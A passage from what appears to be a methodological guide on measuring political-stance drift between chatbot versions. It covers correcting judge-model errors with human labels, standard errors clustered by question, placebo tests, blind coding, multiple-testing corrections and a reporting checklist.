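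Errors that are the same for both versions still shrink real changes. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, a true shift of 10 points appears as 8.

### Correcting the errors with human labels

Researchers can correct a judge's errors without assuming that its error rates stay constant, by having people label a random sample of answers from each version. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their method design-based supervised learning. It replaces each answer's label with

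Ỹ = g + (R / π) × (Y − g).

- g is a prediction of the human label, based on the judge's label and anything else known about the answer.
- R is 1 if a person labeled the answer and 0 if not.
- π is the probability that the researcher would select the answer for human labeling.
- Y is the human label, for example 1 for left-leaning and 0 for anything else.

Suppose the prediction for an answer is 0.8, the human label would be 0, and people label one answer in ten. If nobody labels this answer, Ỹ is 0.8. If somebody does, Ỹ is 0.8 + 10 × (0 − 0.8) = −7.2. Neither value makes sense as a label for a single answer, but their weighted average, 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−7.2), is 0, the same as the human label. Over many answers, the large corrections to the labeled ones offset the errors in the rest.

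Drift is the difference between the two versions' average Ỹ. In the example above, the human labels would show that the classifier overstated the old version's left-leaning share by about 4 points and understated the new version's by about 5.5. Correcting these errors would remove the false drop, apart from sampling error. The researcher can also use Ỹ in a regression that controls for topic.

Egami and colleagues divide the texts into groups and predict each group's labels with a model trained on the other groups, so that the predictions don't fit the human labels too closely.

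The method works even if the judge is badly biased, but the researcher must know each answer's probability of being selected for human labeling, and that probability must be above zero. The researcher can therefore label a larger random share of the hedged answers, but can't just pick the most interesting ones. The human labels must also be accurate. All the answers must be available at the time of sampling, so each new model version needs fresh labels.

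Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. The table shows three tasks in which they used 100 human labels to estimate how common each category was. Coverage is how often a 95 percent confidence interval contained the true value, so it should be about 95 percent.

| Task | Language model's accuracy | Coverage, model's labels alone | Coverage, corrected | Typical error, human labels alone | Typical error, corrected |
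|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 0.6% | 96.2% | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 67.2% | 94.0% | 3.7 points | 3.2 points |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 0.0% | 94.8% | 5.0 points | 4.9 points |

The correction made the intervals trustworthy in all three tasks, but it added little precision over using the 100 human labels alone, especially when the model was inaccurate. In a simulation where the researchers ignored the model's errors, even a model that was 90 percent accurate produced 95 percent intervals that contained the true value only 40 percent of the time.

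Detecting a small drift therefore takes many human labels. In the example with 30 percent left-leaning answers, a researcher with a large archive and 200 human labels per version could measure the change to within about 6 percentage points either way. Getting within 2 points would take about 1,900 labels per version, compared with about 4,000 using human labels alone, without the classifier.

Human labels contain errors too, and careful coders can disagree about stance. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) addresses this by applying the correction twice. Ordinary coders label a random sample, and an expert decides the correct labels for a random part of it. The expert's decisions correct the coders' labels, which then correct the judge's. The expert can review more of the cases where coders disagree, but must also review some where they agree.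 In experiments, the method reduced the typical error by 10 to 17 percent compared with using only the expert's labels. It can't correct the expert's political bias, because it treats the expert's decisions as the truth.

Some economists think researchers should not use language models for measurement without such labels. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan argue in *Large Language Models* (2025) that valid conclusions require more than the model's outputs. An earlier version of the paper (2024) advises researchers not to use a language model for measurement if they can't collect validation data and model the errors. This advice is sensible for a study that claims to have found a small drift, but an uncorrected judge can still help researchers decide where to look.

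### Estimating uncertainty by question

Repeated answers to one question are not independent evidence about a chatbot's politics. If it changed its mind about rent control, 100 answers about rent control will all show the same change. The standard error of the average drift is approximately

√[σ(d)² / Q + 2 × σ(r)² / (Q × R)],

where Q is the number of questions and R is the number of answers to each question from each version. σ(d) is the standard deviation of the true change across questions, and σ(r) is the standard deviation of repeated answers to the same question. With σ(d) = 0.3 and σ(r) = 0.4, the results are:

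| Questions | Answers per question, per version | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 0.055 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.046 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.028 |

Asking four times as many questions halves the standard error, while asking the same questions four times as often barely reduces it. With 50 questions and 100 answers to each, the correct standard error is 0.043. A researcher who treated the 5,000 pairs of old and new answers as independent would report a standard error of about 0.009.

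The bootstrap is a simple way to get this right. The researcher draws questions at random with replacement, keeping all of both versions' answers to each question together, then recalculates the drift, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty. This treats the questions as a sample from a wider set of possible questions. If the study is only about these 50 questions, the first term under the square root disappears, and the researcher should say so in the report.

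When a study compares time periods rather than model versions, the day may be the right unit of analysis, because all of a day's answers may come from the same temporary configuration. For Claude Sonnet 5's unusual days, Vasilyev calculated one average per day, then compared the observed difference between the unusual days and the rest with the differences produced by all 475,020 ways of choosing 6 days out of 29.

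### Placebo tests

A drift measure should find nothing when stance has not changed. Placebo tests check this on the study's own material.

| Placebo | What the researcher does | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Collects two batches of answers from one version | Random variation that looks like drift |
| Paraphrase | Rewords saved answers but keeps their stance and reasons | Sensitivity to particular words |
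| Length and formatting | Makes answers longer or shorter, or adds headings and lists | Sensitivity to style |
| Topic mix | Draws more of one version's saved answers from some topics | A composition effect |

Repeated sampling is especially important for measures that can't be negative, such as the distance between two sets of phrases, because small samples make these measures greater than zero even when nothing has changed. The two batches sampled for this check should be the same size as those in the real comparison.

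The style changes in a placebo test should also be as large as the real ones. When Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to its new app, the average comment on a presidential action grew from 31 to 90 characters. A placebo test for that change would need to nearly triple the length of the old comments without adding arguments.

If a language model does the rewriting, people should check a sample to make sure the stance has not changed. Testing caveats separately from headings and greetings is safer, because a caveat can also weaken the stance.

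Suppose the real comparison shows a move of −0.08 and the length placebo shows −0.06. The researcher can't subtract the two and report −0.02, because the artificial rewriting won't match the new version's style exactly. But most of the apparent drift could be due to length, so the study should not claim a change in stance.

A placebo result that is not statistically significant may be uninformative. If its confidence interval runs from −0.10 to +0.08, the placebo test has not ruled out an error as large as the measured drift. The researcher needs to collect more answers from the model and cannot yet say that the measure passed.

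A measure that always returned zero would pass every placebo test. Each study should therefore also include some answers with their stance deliberately reversed, and some with smaller changes, to check that the measure can detect drift of the size the study reports.

### Changing the references and the judge

The result should not depend on one set of reference texts. A researcher using Wordscores could replace politicians' speeches with policy papers, and one using a judge with anchor answers could have a different model write the anchors. The researcher should score both versions with each set. If one reasonable set shows a move left and another a move right, the study has not established the direction of drift.

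Preprocessing, the subject of Denny and Spirling's article, needs similar checks. Seven yes-or-no choices, such as whether to delete common words or numbers, give 2⁷ = 128 ways to prepare the same text. A researcher who tried many of them and reported only the most striking result could find drift in almost any set of outputs. It is better to choose one in advance and show how the result varies across the others. Parschan argues that such settings are part of the measurement rather than technical details.

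A second judge model is another useful check. Licht and colleagues found that language models scoring the same texts often agreed only moderately, even when the models came from the same family. But agreement between judges would not prove that their scores were correct, since both could wrongly score hedging as moderation.

### Blind human coding

People should therefore read some of the answers without knowing which model version produced them. These can come from the random sample used for design-based supervised learning. The researcher should remove dates and model names, have at least two people code each answer, and report how often they agree. It also helps to recruit coders with different politics and check whether they find drift in the same direction.

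For small changes, coders can make the same pairwise comparisons as a judge model, with the option to answer "no difference". If nothing has changed and they choose one version over the other in 200 independent pairs, they should pick the new version in roughly 43 to 57 percent of them.

An answer's style can still reveal which model version produced it, so after the coding is finished, the researcher can ask the coders to guess which answers are newer. If they guess well, the coding was not fully blind, and their expectations about the company or its latest model could have affected the results.

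### Testing many topics

If a study tests 20 unchanged topics at the 5 percent level and the tests are independent, it has a 64 percent chance of falsely detecting drift in at least one of them. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each topic would need a p-value below 0.0025.

Bonferroni's correction can hide real changes when there are many topics. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. For 20 tests, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 × 1/20, the second with 0.05 × 2/20 and so on, and finds the last one that is below its threshold. That result and all those with smaller p-values count as findings. When the tests are independent, this keeps the expected share of false findings at or below 5 percent. The method suits a search for topics that deserve closer study, while Bonferroni's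 correction is better when even one false claim would be a serious problem.

Both corrections must include every test the researcher ran, including those with other judges, prompts and scales. Choosing one main result and the dates in advance reduces the problem, as does at least using a date that someone else set, as Vasilyev did with the release of Claude Opus 5.5.

### A reporting checklist

A report on drift should state:

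- **The quantity:** the versions or dates, the questions and their weights, the scale, and whether the study covers an app or a model.
- **The data:** all prompts and answers, with times, model identifiers, settings and failed requests.
- **The instrument:** the exact judge or word-count method, its codebook or reference texts, and anything that changed during the study.
- **The components of the change:** the composition effect, the change within each topic, and the change in how often the model takes a side.
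- **The classification errors:** sensitivity and specificity for each version separately, and how the researcher chose the answers for human labeling.
- **The uncertainty:** a confidence interval, the unit the researcher resampled, and the sources of error the interval leaves out.
- **The placebo results:** the apparent drift in each test, with its own interval, next to the main result.
- **The alternatives:** results with other references, judges and preprocessing, and the number of comparisons the researcher made.
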